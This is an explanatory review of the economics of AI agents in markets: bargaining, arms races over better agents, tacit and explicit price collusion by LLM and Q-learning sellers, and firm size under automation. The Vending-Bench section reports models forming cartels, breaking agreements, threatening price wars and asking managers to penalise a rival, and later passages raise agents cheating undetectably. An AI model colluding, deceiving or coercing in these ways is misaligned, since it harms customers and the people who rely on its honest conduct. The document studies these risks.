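| Gemini-3-Pro sells | 43.0% | 53.9% | 61.2% |
| Qwen3-Max sells | 66.4% | 79.0% | 91.4% |

Averaged across both roles, Gemini-3-Pro won 57% of the surplus against the other two companies' models, compared with 49% for GPT-5.2 and 44% for Qwen3-Max. Liang and Xu conclude that Gemini was the strongest bargainer against other companies' models and that Qwen was the weakest seller.

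Their ranking of buyers is misleading because the models faced different opponents. Gemini's average as a buyer includes its easy wins against Qwen as a seller, but Qwen's average leaves out its even easier wins against itself. Qwen was the best buyer, getting the largest share against every seller. GPT-5.2, from a different company, was the best seller. It kept the most against two of the three buyers and was less than half a point behind Gemini against the third.

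Qwen's advantage as a buyer would shrink if delay were expensive, because it needed more than four rounds on average to reach a deal with the other companies' sellers. These rankings may not last, since companies keep replacing their models. Even so, a company might get better deals by using different models for buying and selling.

### The contest to own the better agent

Suppose two principals bargain over a surplus of 10. Equally good agents split it 5–5, while a better agent wins 7–3 against a basic one. The basic agent is free and the better one costs 1.5. The table shows what each principal has left after paying for its agent.

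| | B uses the basic agent | B uses the better agent |
|---|---|---|
| A uses the basic agent | A keeps 5, B keeps 5 | A keeps 3, B keeps 5.5 |
| A uses the better agent | A keeps 5.5, B keeps 3 | A keeps 3.5, B keeps 3.5 |

A keeps 0.5 more by buying the better agent, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore buy it, split the surplus 5–5 as before, and end up with 3.5 each instead of 5 after paying for it. The agent's provider collects the other 3. It could charge each side almost 2 and both would still buy the better agent, which would give the provider almost 4 of the 10.

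This draws demand to the best model even though there is no network effect. A network effect would make the agent more valuable to A if B bought it too. Here, the upgrade is worth 2 to A whether or not B buys it, and B's purchase makes A worse off. The leader also has no protection against a better newcomer. If another company released an agent that could beat the current best one 7–3 at a similar price, both principals would have the same reason to switch.

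The winner of such a contest could be a model developer rather than an agent provider. If many providers rent the best model, customers can get it from any of them, so the result is a monoculture instead of one company with most of the users.

Liang and Xu's results for two OpenAI models resemble the invented contest. These are the average profits from a contract, before any charge for the agents:

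| | Buyer uses GPT-5-mini | Buyer uses GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller uses GPT-5-mini | Buyer $655, seller $777 | Buyer $824, seller $680 |
| Seller uses GPT-5.2 | Buyer $562, seller $931 | Buyer $607, seller $926 |

Each side earned more with GPT-5.2 than with GPT-5-mini, whichever model the other side used, though the $45 that a buyer gained by upgrading against a GPT-5.2 seller is small enough that it could be due to chance. When both sides used GPT-5.2, their combined profit was about $100 higher than when both used GPT-5-mini, because the stronger agents agreed on better contracts. An arms race between agents can therefore create some value, but here the seller got all of the gain and the buyer ended up $48 worse off than when both used GPT-5-mini.

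### What weakens the pull

A better agent is worth buying only if it wins enough extra surplus to cover its cost. If two basic agents would split a surplus of 10 evenly, an upgrade that costs 1.5 must win more than 65% of the surplus against a basic agent. If the surplus is 100, 52% is enough. Competition for better agents should therefore be strongest in large deals, such as house sales and company contracts. A firm that makes thousands of small deals may also find the upgrade worthwhile if one subscription covers them all.

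Most shops don't haggle. If a stain remover costs $6 for everyone, an agent can save money by finding a cheaper shop but not by bargaining well. Haggling is more common between businesses, and Walmart already uses agents from a company called Pactum to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers. Posted prices may become less common if agents make haggling easy enough for ordinary purchases.

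Two companies that deal with each other regularly could agree to use basic agents or settle prices with a fixed formula. In the invented contest, a principal that broke such an agreement would keep 5.5 instead of 5 in the current deal, but only 3.5 in each later deal once the other side upgraded too. Honoring the agreement is better as long as each principal values the next deal at least a quarter as much as the current one. An agreement to use basic agents works only if each side can tell which agent the other is using. Participants in Project Deal couldn't reliably tell which model had worked for them, so they would probably have found it even harder to identify the other side's.

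Close rivals limit what the leader can charge. Suppose that against the best agent, a second agent wins 4.5 of the 10, while a copy of the best agent wins 5. If the best agent costs 1.5 and the second costs 1, a principal facing the best agent keeps 3.5 with either. The weaker agent can therefore stay in the market by charging slightly less, and competition between the two pushes both prices down.

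Customers also have to notice that a better agent gets better terms before they pay for one. A shopper who makes a few purchases a month may never find out, whereas a large retailer can try two models on a thousand negotiations each and compare the profits. Retailers may therefore be the first to buy the strongest agents, while many of their customers keep using free ones. Zhu and colleagues worry about this kind of mismatch, in which shoppers use small models on their phones to bargain with merchants who use large models in the cloud.

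## Can many agents behave like one seller?

If sellers' agents all keep their prices high, each can earn more than it would by competing, and many separate agents can charge almost as much as a monopolist. In experiments, language models have kept prices high without being told to cooperate and with no way to communicate except through their prices. However, most of those experiments had only two sellers, and in one that went up to five, the effect almost disappeared.

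Economists call this collusion. It is explicit if the sellers agree on a price, as in a cartel, and tacit if each just expects that cutting its price won't be profitable.

### How patient the sellers must be

Suppose two agents sell rival travel guides as downloads, so an extra copy costs them nothing. Each day, each agent charges $4 or $6 and sells this many copies:

12 − 2 × its own price + its rival's price

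| | B charges $6 | B charges $4 |
|---|---|---|
| A charges $6 | A earns $36, B earns $36 | A earns $24, B earns $40 |
| A charges $4 | A earns $40, B earns $24 | A earns $32, B earns $32 |

If they met only once, each would charge $4, because that earns more whatever the other charges. A monopolist that owned both guides would charge $6.

Now suppose they meet every day, and each charges $6 until somebody charges $4, after which both charge $4 for ever. As in Rubinstein's bargaining model, let a dollar in the next round be worth d dollars now. An agent that keeps to $6 earns 36 + 36d + 36d² and so on, which adds up to 36/(1 − d). An agent that cuts its price earns 40 today and 32 on every later day. The high price lasts if

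36/(1 − d) ≥ 40 + 32d/(1 − d)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − d gives 36 ≥ 40 − 8d, so d must be at least 0.5. In general, the sellers' patience must be at least

(profit from cutting − profit at the high price) / (profit from cutting − profit in the price war)

Slow detection makes collusion harder. If the rival takes two days to notice a cut, the condition becomes d² ≥ 0.5, and d must be at least 0.71.

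A high price is also harder to sustain with more sellers. Suppose n sellers offer an identical product and each earns 1/n of the monopoly profit while the price stays high. A seller who undercuts the rest gets every customer for a day, but the price war that follows leaves nobody any profit. The high price therefore lasts only if d is at least 1 − 1/n, which is 0.8 for five sellers and 0.95 for twenty.

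Agents can change their prices very often, which makes those numbers easier to reach. A seller that discounts future money at 10% a year has a daily patience of about 0.9997, which in this model is enough for more than 3,800 sellers to keep a high price. Impatience alone is therefore unlikely to stop agents that reprice every day from doing so. They are more likely to fail because they can't settle on the same high price without talking, or can't tell when one of them has cut it.

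### Algorithms that learned to charge more

The modern evidence starts with *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello, 2020). Its sellers were programs that used Q-learning. Each program kept a running estimate of how much each price earns in each situation, usually picked the price with the highest estimate, and occasionally tried another at random. Two such programs, which knew only their own past results, ended up charging more than competitive sellers would. If one cut its price, the other punished it by cutting its own for a while, and then both went back to the high price.

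Economists doubted that this would happen in real shops, because Q-learning needs long and costly training and competitors can easily exploit it. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) tested whether language models, which need no such training, would do the same.

Two GPT-4 agents competed in the same kind of market for 300 rounds. Each agent saw the prices from the last 100 rounds along with its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for itself. Each was instructed to maximise long-run profit. The instructions didn't mention collusion or that the competitor was also a computer.

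The wording of the instructions had a large effect on prices. One version repeated that the agent should avoid anything that hurt profit. The other encouraged risky experiments and pointed out that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. Both versions produced prices above the competitive level in 21 runs each, but the first produced much higher prices, sometimes higher than a monopolist would charge. When the researchers asked agents with the first version whether a lower price would usually sell more, they answered yes 20 times out of 20, so they didn't lack the information about undercutting.

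Prices in this table are averages over the last 50 rounds, in units of the production cost.

| Sellers | Average price | Distance from competitive to monopoly price |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive benchmark | 1.47 | 0% |
| GPT-4, instructions that mention undercutting | 1.69 | about 49% |
| GPT-4, same instructions plus a preference for earlier profit | 1.69 | about 48% |
| GPT-5.2, instructions that stress profit | 1.79 | about 71% |
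| Monopoly benchmark | 1.92 | 100% |

The GPT-5.2 runs date from February 2026, so two years of progress hadn't removed the tendency. Fish and colleagues describe GPT-5.2's average price as about halfway to the monopoly level, but that description fits the median price of 1.72 better than the average. Its profits were only 43% of the way to the monopoly level.

Agents can also collude as buyers. In a repeated auction between two GPT-4 bidders who valued the item equally, bidders reminded that lower bids mean higher profits each earned an average profit of 11.5% of the item's value, compared with 0.6% for those reminded that higher bids win more often. Sellers may also share out customers. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language models that chose how much of several products to supply divided the market between them.

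### More sellers and mixed sellers

Real markets rarely consist of two identical agents. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied one feature of the sellers at a time. The sellers were agents running on versions of the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1, and the researchers made an agent patient or short-sighted by changing the period over which it had to maximise profit.

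| Sellers | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with less access to its rival's past prices | 7% |
| One larger model, one smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| One patient agent, one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| One patient agent, one Q-learning program that has stopped learning | 2% |
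| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

The results for patience and data match the theory. The result for three sellers is odd, since collusion should get harder with more sellers. Some of the increase may come from the benchmark, because three competing sellers charge less than two, which puts the same high price further above the competitive level. In Fish and colleagues' market, adding a third seller would widen the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices from 31% to 46%.

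Five agents did not begin colluding during the experiment, although the simple model with daily repricing allows collusion among thousands of sellers. This result is the best reason to doubt that a crowded market of independent agents would collude tacitly. But the experiment covered only one family of models and a limited number of rounds, and agents in a real market could keep adjusting for years.

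The two experiments seem to give conflicting results about patience. When Fish and colleagues told GPT-4 that earlier profit is better than later profit, its prices didn't change and it mentioned price wars more often, whereas Keppo and colleagues' short-sighted agents competed fully. This is probably because Fish and colleagues added only a mild preference. A company that wants its agent to compete would probably have to change the agent's goal rather than add a sentence to its instructions. However, Keppo and colleagues found in a further test that explicit instructions to avoid collusion affect how agents behave.

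### Cartels in the vending machine market

Agents that can email each other sometimes collude by written agreement, not just tacitly. In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by the AI testing company Andon Labs, each model runs a vending machine near its competitors' machines for a simulated year. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 competed in the simulation and emailed one another under pseudonyms, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026).

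Inc. Russia reports that Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15 for drinks that cost $1.50. Once the others agreed, Sol charged $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. When Opus matched Sol's price the next day, Sol asked the simulation's managers to fine or disqualify Opus. Opus proposed or joined cartels in all six games and broke eleven agreements, compared with two for Sol and one for Kimi. Opus also offered competitors wholesale discounts if they charged the retail prices it wanted, and threatened a price war if they refused.

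Two months later, three newer models played four games without colluding. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports about thirty occasions on which Opus 5.5 considered collusion and rejected it. Competition seems to have reduced the three models' earnings, which were 12% to 27% lower than when each ran a machine alone.

This isn't a steady improvement. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found fewer cartels than with earlier Claude models, but Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that the later Fable 5 was the only model in its round to start price collusion. Opponents also changed from round to round, and a model can't form a cartel without a willing partner. The models knew they were in a simulation. *Andon Labs*, a reference page on the company's tests, notes that the instructions in an earlier round threatened to shut down the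 less profitable agents. Such a threat is a strong incentive to behave ruthlessly.

The tests also miss the kind of collusion that Fish and colleagues found. Andon Labs can count emails that propose a price floor, but its reports don't compare prices with a competitive benchmark. A model trained to refuse to join any cartel could still avoid cutting prices because rivals might retaliate.

### Petrol stations and the argument over punishment

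The best-known field evidence comes from Germany, where petrol stations began using pricing algorithms around 2017. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024) compared places with just two competing stations. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) reports their finding that profit margins rose after both stations adopted the software but not when only one did. The economists had no list of the software's customers, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how stations set prices.

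That pattern is hard to explain if the software merely predicted demand better, because a single station using it would then have gained too. Brown and MacKay (2023) found that one seller with faster pricing technology can raise everybody's prices, because a slower rival has little reason to cut its price if the fast one will match it within minutes. That explanation doesn't fit the German pattern well either, since adoption by one station wasn't enough to raise prices there.

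Economists still disagree about what such algorithms learn. Calvano and colleagues saw punishment, but Abada and Lambin (2023) think the algorithms may just have explored too little. Suppose a learning program selling travel guides tries $4 on a day when its rival does too. It earns $32 instead of its usual $36, so it rates $4 as a bad price. It never learns that charging $4 against a rival at $6 would earn $40. Both programs stay at $6, although neither would punish the other for cutting its price.

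Hadfield and Koh cite a related finding by Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2024) on trading algorithms. Random noise can make aggressive trading look unprofitable a few times, and the algorithms then avoid it permanently.

The difference matters because poor exploration is easier to fix. Abada and Lambin found that forcing algorithms to explore more moved prices towards the competitive level. If sellers do punish price cuts, an agent that explores more will just learn that cutting isn't profitable. An investigator could test for this by making one agent cut its price and watching the other. If the other doesn't respond, the first agent had failed to find a profitable price cut.

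The evidence suggests, though not conclusively, that language models keep prices high because they expect competitors to punish price cuts. Fish and colleagues reset their simulation to earlier points and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent then set substantially higher prices. Agents also tended to respond to a competitor's price cuts with their own, which faded over several rounds. But only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' original plans mentioned a price war. The test shows that such a sentence can raise prices, but not that concern about price wars explains most of the high prices in the experiment.

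### Agents that can read each other's code

Agents can sustain a high price without repeated interaction if they can inspect each other's programs. Under the rule from Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004), each travel-guide seller's program would charge $6 if the other program was identical and $4 otherwise. Both sellers would earn $36 even if they met only once. A seller that submitted any other program would face a rival charging $4 and earn at most $32, so the high price would last however impatient the sellers were.

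But under this rule, two sellers who wrote their programs separately would compete even if the programs differed only by a blank line. Caspar Oesterheld's *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019) offers a rule that depends on what the other program does instead of how its code looks. The agent usually simulates its opponent and copies the simulated action. It sometimes cooperates without simulating anything, because two agents that always simulated each other would never finish.

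Suppose an agent charges $6 outright a tenth of the time and otherwise simulates the other seller and copies its price. Two such agents always charge $6, because each chain of simulations eventually reaches an agent that charges $6 outright, after ten steps on average, and every earlier step copies that price. Against such an agent, a seller that always charges $4 earns $40 a tenth of the time and $32 otherwise. Its average of $32.80 is less than the $36 it would earn by cooperating. Two agents can cooperate this way even if their programs have no lines of code in common.

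Agents may be able to cooperate without seeing each other's code. In *Similarity-Based Cooperative Equilibrium*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) let players see only a number that measures how different they are, and proved that this can support cooperation. But it matters a great deal what the number measures, because a seller could copy its rival's agent in every respect except that it undercuts at the last moment, and a measure of general similarity would hardly change.

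It is less clear what an agent should do if it merely believes that its rival resembles it. Suppose the two choose the same price with probability q. If the agent chooses $6, it can expect 36q + 24(1 − q), and if it chooses $4, it can expect 32q + 40(1 − q). The first amount is larger if q is above 0.8. But choosing $6 is only evidence that the rival will do the same, not a cause of it, and decision theorists disagree about whether to act on such evidence. A developer who trains the model behind both agents doesn't face this problem, because the developer's decision changes both prices.

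The same techniques can support honest trade. A buyer and a seller who will never meet again may each fear that the other will take the money or the goods and disappear. If each agent can verify that the other will deliver, they can trade without a platform to guarantee the sale. Both parties gain from such a trade, whereas a cartel profits at its customers' expense. Two companies could also use these techniques to enforce an agreement to bargain with basic agents instead of paying for better ones. A ban on mutual inspection would stop these uses as well as cartels.

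### One provider behind many sellers

Competing sellers may not need to inspect anything to collude if they all buy their agents from the same company. That company could sell agents that keep prices high, which Hadfield and Koh call "backdoor collusion".

In the travel-guide market, the provider could offer an agent that sets a price of $6 if the rival is also a customer of the provider and $4 if not. Each seller earns $36 a day with the agent and $32 without it, so each would pay up to $4 a day for it. Neither seller has asked anybody to collude, and neither needs to know what its rival uses. The agent has to set the lower price against a rival that doesn't use it, because if it always charged $6, a seller could drop it, undercut the other and earn $40.

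The provider needn't intend any of this. It might test several versions of its agent and keep the one that earned its customers the most. If all the petrol stations in a town are customers, that would tend to be the version that avoids price wars, but if only one station in ten is a customer, an agent that holds its price would just lose sales. The danger depends on the provider's share of each local market, which can be high even if its national share is modest.

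A California lawsuit accuses petrol companies, including Marathon and Circle K, of using a pricing system called Kalibrate to keep prices high (Rico, 2026, *AI is helping gas stations collude to raise California fuel prices*). The plaintiffs allege that stations gave Kalibrate their pricing decisions and their confidential cost and volume data, and that it warned them of a "downward spiral" to discourage them from undercutting competitors. A court has yet to decide whether the allegations are true.

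Sellers that use different providers might still behave alike. Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models that picked wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them.

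Agreement on exam questions suggests that a market with five developers may have less variety than one would expect from that number. It doesn't establish that the models would agree on prices, and shared habits could just as easily lead every seller to start a price war. Fish and colleagues report that they later found the tendency to charge high prices, to varying degrees, in Claude and Gemini models too.

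Monoculture also makes a remedy easier to apply. If every seller used the same model, its developer could train it not to collude and reach them all with one update, but a mistake in that update would spread just as quickly.

### What pulls prices back down

High prices attract new sellers, and in Keppo and colleagues' experiment, adding a fourth and a fifth seller brought prices down. But a newcomer that rents the same pricing agent as everyone else may charge the same high price. Entry lowers prices most when the newcomer uses a different kind of agent or has a different goal, such as winning customers quickly.

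Using different models does not reliably keep prices competitive. Mixing a language model with a Q-learning program kept prices close to the competitive level, but mixing a large model with a smaller one barely helped. The larger model set the high price and the smaller one followed it. Keppo and colleagues suggest that authorities should promote different algorithms and check whether a merger would give competing sellers the same objectives.

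Buyers' agents that compare every shop have two opposite effects on collusion between sellers. They make undercutting more tempting, because the seller with the lowest price can win far more customers. They also make a price war more damaging to sellers, and rival sellers' agents can find a public price within seconds, just as shoppers' agents can. In the simple model with identical products, where every shopper finds the cheapest seller, two sellers still need a patience (discount factor) of only 0.5 to keep prices high.

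A buyer's agent can do more good by negotiating a discount in private. The seller that offers the discount then keeps its extra customers until rival sellers notice. If they never notice, the sellers can't sustain the high price, however patient they are. This advantage of haggling over posted prices does not depend on which side has the better agent.

Competition law is much more effective against explicit cartels than tacit ones. In the United States, sellers who agree on a price break the law, but those who independently charge the same high price generally don't. Sol's email about a $2.15 floor would be excellent evidence of an agreement. In the case of Fish and colleagues' agents, a prosecutor would have only two price lists and an instruction to maximise profit as evidence.

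A company can't escape liability by blaming its software. Prompers, Ford and Plötz, of the law firm Linklaters, expect regulators to ask whether the company could have predicted or prevented the outcome. Daniel Glad, a senior official at the US Department of Justice, said in May 2026, "'The model did it' is not compliance." But the outcome is hard to predict when a harmless-looking sentence in the instructions can move prices so much. A company would have to run its agent against likely competitors and measure what it charges, because reading the instructions won't be enough.

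Authorities can also target the information that collusion depends on. The Justice Department's case against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, focused on data sharing between competitors. Keppo and colleagues found that unequal access to price data cut the excess from 22% to 7%, which supports that approach, although the missing data in their test were a rival's past prices. Shops show their prices to everyone, so a pricing agent could still get much of the data it needs under a rule against sharing confidential data.

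## Will AI agents make firms larger?

Rival sellers have to collude to keep prices high, but if they merge, their new owner can set the price. The number of competitors in a market therefore depends partly on how large firms can grow. AI agents remove some of the human weaknesses that limit a firm's size. They also make it cheaper for firms to buy from other firms, which gives them less reason to expand. There is very little evidence yet on which effect is stronger.

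### Why one firm doesn't produce everything

In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), the economist Ronald Coase argued that firms exist because using markets is costly. A bakery that makes its own boxes doesn't have to find a supplier, haggle over the price or argue about defects, but it does have to manage a box factory. It gains from making things itself as long as managing the work costs less than buying from others. Hadfield and Koh start by asking why, then, one big firm doesn't do all production. As Frank Knight observed in 1933, the prospect of monopoly profit gives every firm a reason to keep expanding, so something must stop it.

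Many of the limits on a firm's size come from the people in it. People communicate slowly, and *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) cites an estimate that conscious reasoning handles as little as 60 bits of information a second. Much of what people know is also tacit, meaning they can use it but can't fully explain it, as when a baker feels that dough is ready. And most people would rather work less for the same wage, so a firm has to pay managers to watch them, and more managers to watch the managers.

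Coordination costs grow faster than the firm. Ten workers form 45 pairs who might need to coordinate, and a hundred form 4,950. A hierarchy cuts the number of conversations, but each message then passes through more people, who may delay it or get it wrong.

Hadfield and Koh think these obstacles are features of humans, not of AI. Agents can exchange information almost instantly, and designers could in principle build them not to shirk, which would make monitoring unnecessary. Building such agents would require designers to get the agents' aims exactly right, which is far from certain.

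### Scale, scope and a sudden jump

The larger a firm is, the more it gains from copying what one agent learns on the job to all its other agents. Suppose a repair company has ten equal branches, and the cost of a repair falls by 20% each time the number of past jobs to learn from doubles. The company has no advantage over ten independent shops if each branch learns only from its own jobs, but if the branches share what they learn, each has ten times as many jobs to learn from, and its repairs cost about 48% as much as an independent shop's. The company keeps this advantage only if it keeps the data to itself. If the provider of its agents learns from the jobs and sells the improved agent to everybody, the independent shops catch up, and the provider gains from scale instead of the company.

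Agents might also widen the range of things a firm does. An agent that has learned to schedule repairs may be good at scheduling deliveries, so a repair company could enter the delivery business without starting from nothing. Easier coordination would let it run both businesses.

*Capability Accumulation and Conglomeratization in the Information Age* (Chen, Elliott and Koh, 2023) models firms that own scarce capabilities that make them competitive in several markets. Firms can merge, split up or acquire capabilities that nobody owns, and an industry is stable when none of these moves is profitable. Hadfield and Koh apply the model to AI and write that, as the cost of organising a firm falls, the economy changes suddenly from many specialised firms to a few large ones that operate across many industries.

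The original paper was about internet conglomerates, where the trigger was that more markets began to reward the same capabilities, making it profitable to own businesses in those markets together. Cheaper organisation has a similar effect, because it makes combinations profitable that were previously too difficult to manage.

A standard result about random networks illustrates why the change can be sudden, though it isn't Chen and colleagues' own model. Suppose a million firms each own one capability, and two firms merge whenever the gain from combining their capabilities exceeds the cost of running them together. If A gains from joining B, and B gains from joining C, all three end up in one firm. If the profitable pairs occur at random, the largest firm's size depends on the average number of profitable partners per capability.

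| Average number of profitable partners | Largest firm's share of all capabilities |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | under 0.01% |
| 0.9 | under 0.2% |
| 1.1 | about 18% |
| 1.5 | about 58% |

The chains soon die out if the average number of partners is below one, but a single chain spreads through much of the economy if it is above one. A small fall in the cost of organising therefore has little effect unless it takes the average past one, in which case the effect can be very large.

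This illustration ignores any cost that rises with the size of the whole firm. If each merger also made the rest of the firm harder to manage, the chains of mergers would stop sooner. Hadfield and Koh don't estimate how far costs would have to fall in practice, so they describe a jump that could happen without predicting whether or when it will.

### A company staffed by copies

Dai (2019) makes the most extreme version of the argument in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly anything a person can do. Dai starts from the advantages that large firms already have, such as spreading fixed costs over more sales. A less familiar advantage is that two monopolies stop overcharging each other when they merge.

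Suppose one company is the only maker of a motor, and another is the only maker of a robot that needs it. Neither has any other costs, and customers buy 12 − P robots at a price of P. Each company adds its own markup:

| | Price of a motor | Price of a robot | Robots sold | Combined profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two companies | 6 | 9 | 3 | 27 |
| One merged company | – | 6 | 6 | 36 |

The merger benefits both the owners and the customers. The benefit would be small if several motor makers competed, because motors would already be cheap. In Dai's account, companies stop merging at some point because the cost of coordinating people grows faster than their number. Employees hide their mistakes, departments fight over budgets, and people spend time checking up on each other.

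Dai points out that most of these costs come from differences in what people want. If every worker were an AGI that tried to do what the chief executive wanted, those costs would almost disappear. Dai sees no efficiency reason why copies of one AGI shouldn't run the whole economy, and suggests that some countries might nationalise their industries under one AGI to outcompete other countries.

But the argument covers only costs that come from conflicting aims. Even perfectly loyal workers can misunderstand a customer or all be wrong about next year's demand. Efficiency is also a narrow standard. Merging two rival robot makers would usually raise the price, even though merging the motor maker with the robot maker lowered it.

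In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2025) imagines Google replacing its 30,000 middle managers with copies of an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The copies would review every product and handle every negotiation. A central "mega-Sundar" would send out specialised copies and absorb what each one learned. Google might reasonably spend $100 billion a year on computing for this one manager, since a single good decision could be worth billions.

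A company like this could also copy a whole team that worked well, or even itself. Patel takes this point from the writer Gwern Branwen, who thinks human companies can't reproduce because they are made up of people. An excellent retailer can open more shops, but it can't copy the people who made the first ones good.

Patel puts only 25% confidence in this picture and doesn't think it has to end in one "gigafirm". A company's internal plans need an outside test, and profits and losses provide one. Without rivals, a company could follow a flawed plan for years without finding out. Ludwig von Mises made a related argument against socialism in 1920. If one firm owned every steel mill and every user of steel, nobody would bid for it, and the firm would struggle to tell whether the steel was worth making. The firm could hold auctions among its departments, but departments run by copies of one AI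 with the same goal may not bid the way separate owners would.

Patel also expects one agency problem to get worse. The AI managers would have complete information about the company, while its shareholders would have no more than they do now. Employees in Dai's company would do what the boss wants, but investors would still have to trust the boss, and they may hesitate to fund an enormous firm they can't check.

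### Buying gets cheaper too

If agents lower the cost of coordinating work, they can also lower the cost of finding suppliers, negotiating with them and checking what they deliver. *The Coasean Singularity?* by Shahidi and colleagues focuses mainly on this second effect. The effect on firm size depends on which cost falls more. Suppose organising an activity costs a firm 10 if it does the work itself and 12 if it buys from a supplier.

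| | Coordinate inside | Buy from outside | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10 | 12 | Keep it inside |
| AI helps buying more | 4 | 3 | Buy it |
| AI helps coordination more | 2 | 3 | Keep it inside |

In the middle row, AI cuts the cost of coordination by 60%, but the firm still gives up the activity because the cost of buying falls by 75%. In the bottom row, the cost of coordination falls by 80% and the firm keeps the activity. If AI cut both costs by the same percentage, no activity would move into or out of the firm. An argument that firms will grow therefore has to show that agents cut the cost of coordination by a larger percentage than the cost of buying, not only that they make firms easier to run.

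The gap between the costs of making and buying also shrinks, from 2 before AI to 1 in either case afterwards. If both costs keep falling, they will hardly affect whether a firm makes something or buys it. Other motives, such as monopoly profit or control of valuable data, could then determine how large firms get.

The balance will probably differ between activities. Agents should find it easy to buy 1,000 standard boxes, because a buyer can specify a box completely and check it on arrival. Developing a new engine with another company is harder, because no contract can cover every surprise. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect contracts to stay incomplete even when machines write them. So a firm might hand its routine work to outsiders while bringing more of its research inside.

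A company's own agents can share everything they know, whereas a supplier's agent has reason to hide the supplier's costs. This favours doing work in-house. The advantage comes from the agents having the same owner rather than from being copies of one another, so copies working for two different companies would still hide the lowest prices their companies would accept.

### Knowledge that only local people have

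Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no central planner could run an economy well, because the necessary knowledge is scattered among millions of people. A shopkeeper knows the customers on their street like peppermint ice cream, and a carrier knows a lorry is returning half empty. For the same reason, a large company leaves many decisions to its branches or to other companies.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think AI weakens this argument by turning local knowledge into data that a headquarters can acquire, and by letting the headquarters process far more data at once. Walmart, for example, can now learn about ice cream sales from its tills. As early as the 1980s, the bakery chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples.

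Their model has a headquarters and N local managers, who could each run a café. Central ownership helps the headquarters coordinate the cafés, but managers put more effort into cafés they own. If only a manager can hold the knowledge needed to run a café, local ownership always creates more value. If the headquarters can acquire that knowledge, central ownership is sure to create more value when

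λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

λ is the factor by which coordination multiplies the return on a manager's effort, α is the share of the ordinary return a manager could earn without headquarters, and K is the number of cafés headquarters can track.

With ten cafés and an α of 0.5, a headquarters that can follow only two cafés needs a λ above about 8. If AI lets it follow all ten, a λ of about 1.6 is enough. Part of this difference arises because the headquarters in the model must own either every café or none, and it gets little from those it can't follow. A real chain that could manage two cafés would buy two and leave the other eight independent, so it would grow gradually as its capacity improved.

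Knowledge can also move from headquarters to local businesses. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that local ownership may become more practical if a headquarters' expertise becomes easy to copy. An independent café, for example, would have one less reason to join a large chain if it could rent an agent that ordered stock as well as the chain's does. However, they expect centralisation to prevail when the parts of a business depend heavily on one another.

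They also mention limits that AI may not remove soon. Models do worse in rare situations with little data, and people may insist that a human make certain decisions. Competition law can also block even a very efficient merger.

### Copies that repeat mistakes or drift apart

Departments that run on copies of one model can miss the same errors, just as firms that use the same model may make the same mistakes. Suppose a checker misses 10% of errors. If a second, independent checker misses 10% of those, 1% of the errors remain. If the second checker is an exact copy of the first and examines the same material in the same way, 10% could remain. A company that runs on copies of one model therefore has a reason to buy some of its checking from outside or employ people to do it.

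Keeping people as the final checkers would preserve a human limit on size, because each person can review only so much. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by the economist Zhong in which the last checker should be the one with the highest rate of correcting errors relative to their rate of introducing new ones. Hadfield and Koh think this is likely to be a person today, but that it could change. In a fact-checking experiment they cite, letting the AI decide alone whenever it was confident enough worked almost as well as the best possible arrangement.

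Copies can also develop different goals, because a company may give them different instructions, memories and further training. An agent rewarded for the number of customers it serves could rush through complaints and leave the refunds to another department's agent. Hadfield and Koh add that agents' preferences might change over time, and that agents might cheat in ways that people can't detect. The company would then have to pay for monitoring again.

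Some of the remedies come from human organisations. Hadfield and Koh cite an experiment in which learning agents cooperated better when they could write formal contracts. People in firms also rely on informal understandings, which work because colleagues expect to deal with each other again and can return favours. To copy this, a company might have to give its agents records of past behaviour and some kind of money. Its internal organisation would then look much like a market, and the company would lose much of the advantage of doing the work itself instead of buying from outsiders.

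### What firms have done so far

No company yet works the way Patel describes. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's closest example is Anthropic's Project Vend, in which a Claude model made the key decisions for a small shop in 2025 and failed to turn a profit.

Earlier information technology seems to have favoured large firms. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig report that companies that invested heavily in it grew larger, mostly in sales rather than headcount. In US retail, the four largest firms' share rose from less than 15% in the 1970s to over 40% today. Technology explains only part of that rise, and agents can negotiate with suppliers, which database software can't do, so AI may not repeat the pattern.

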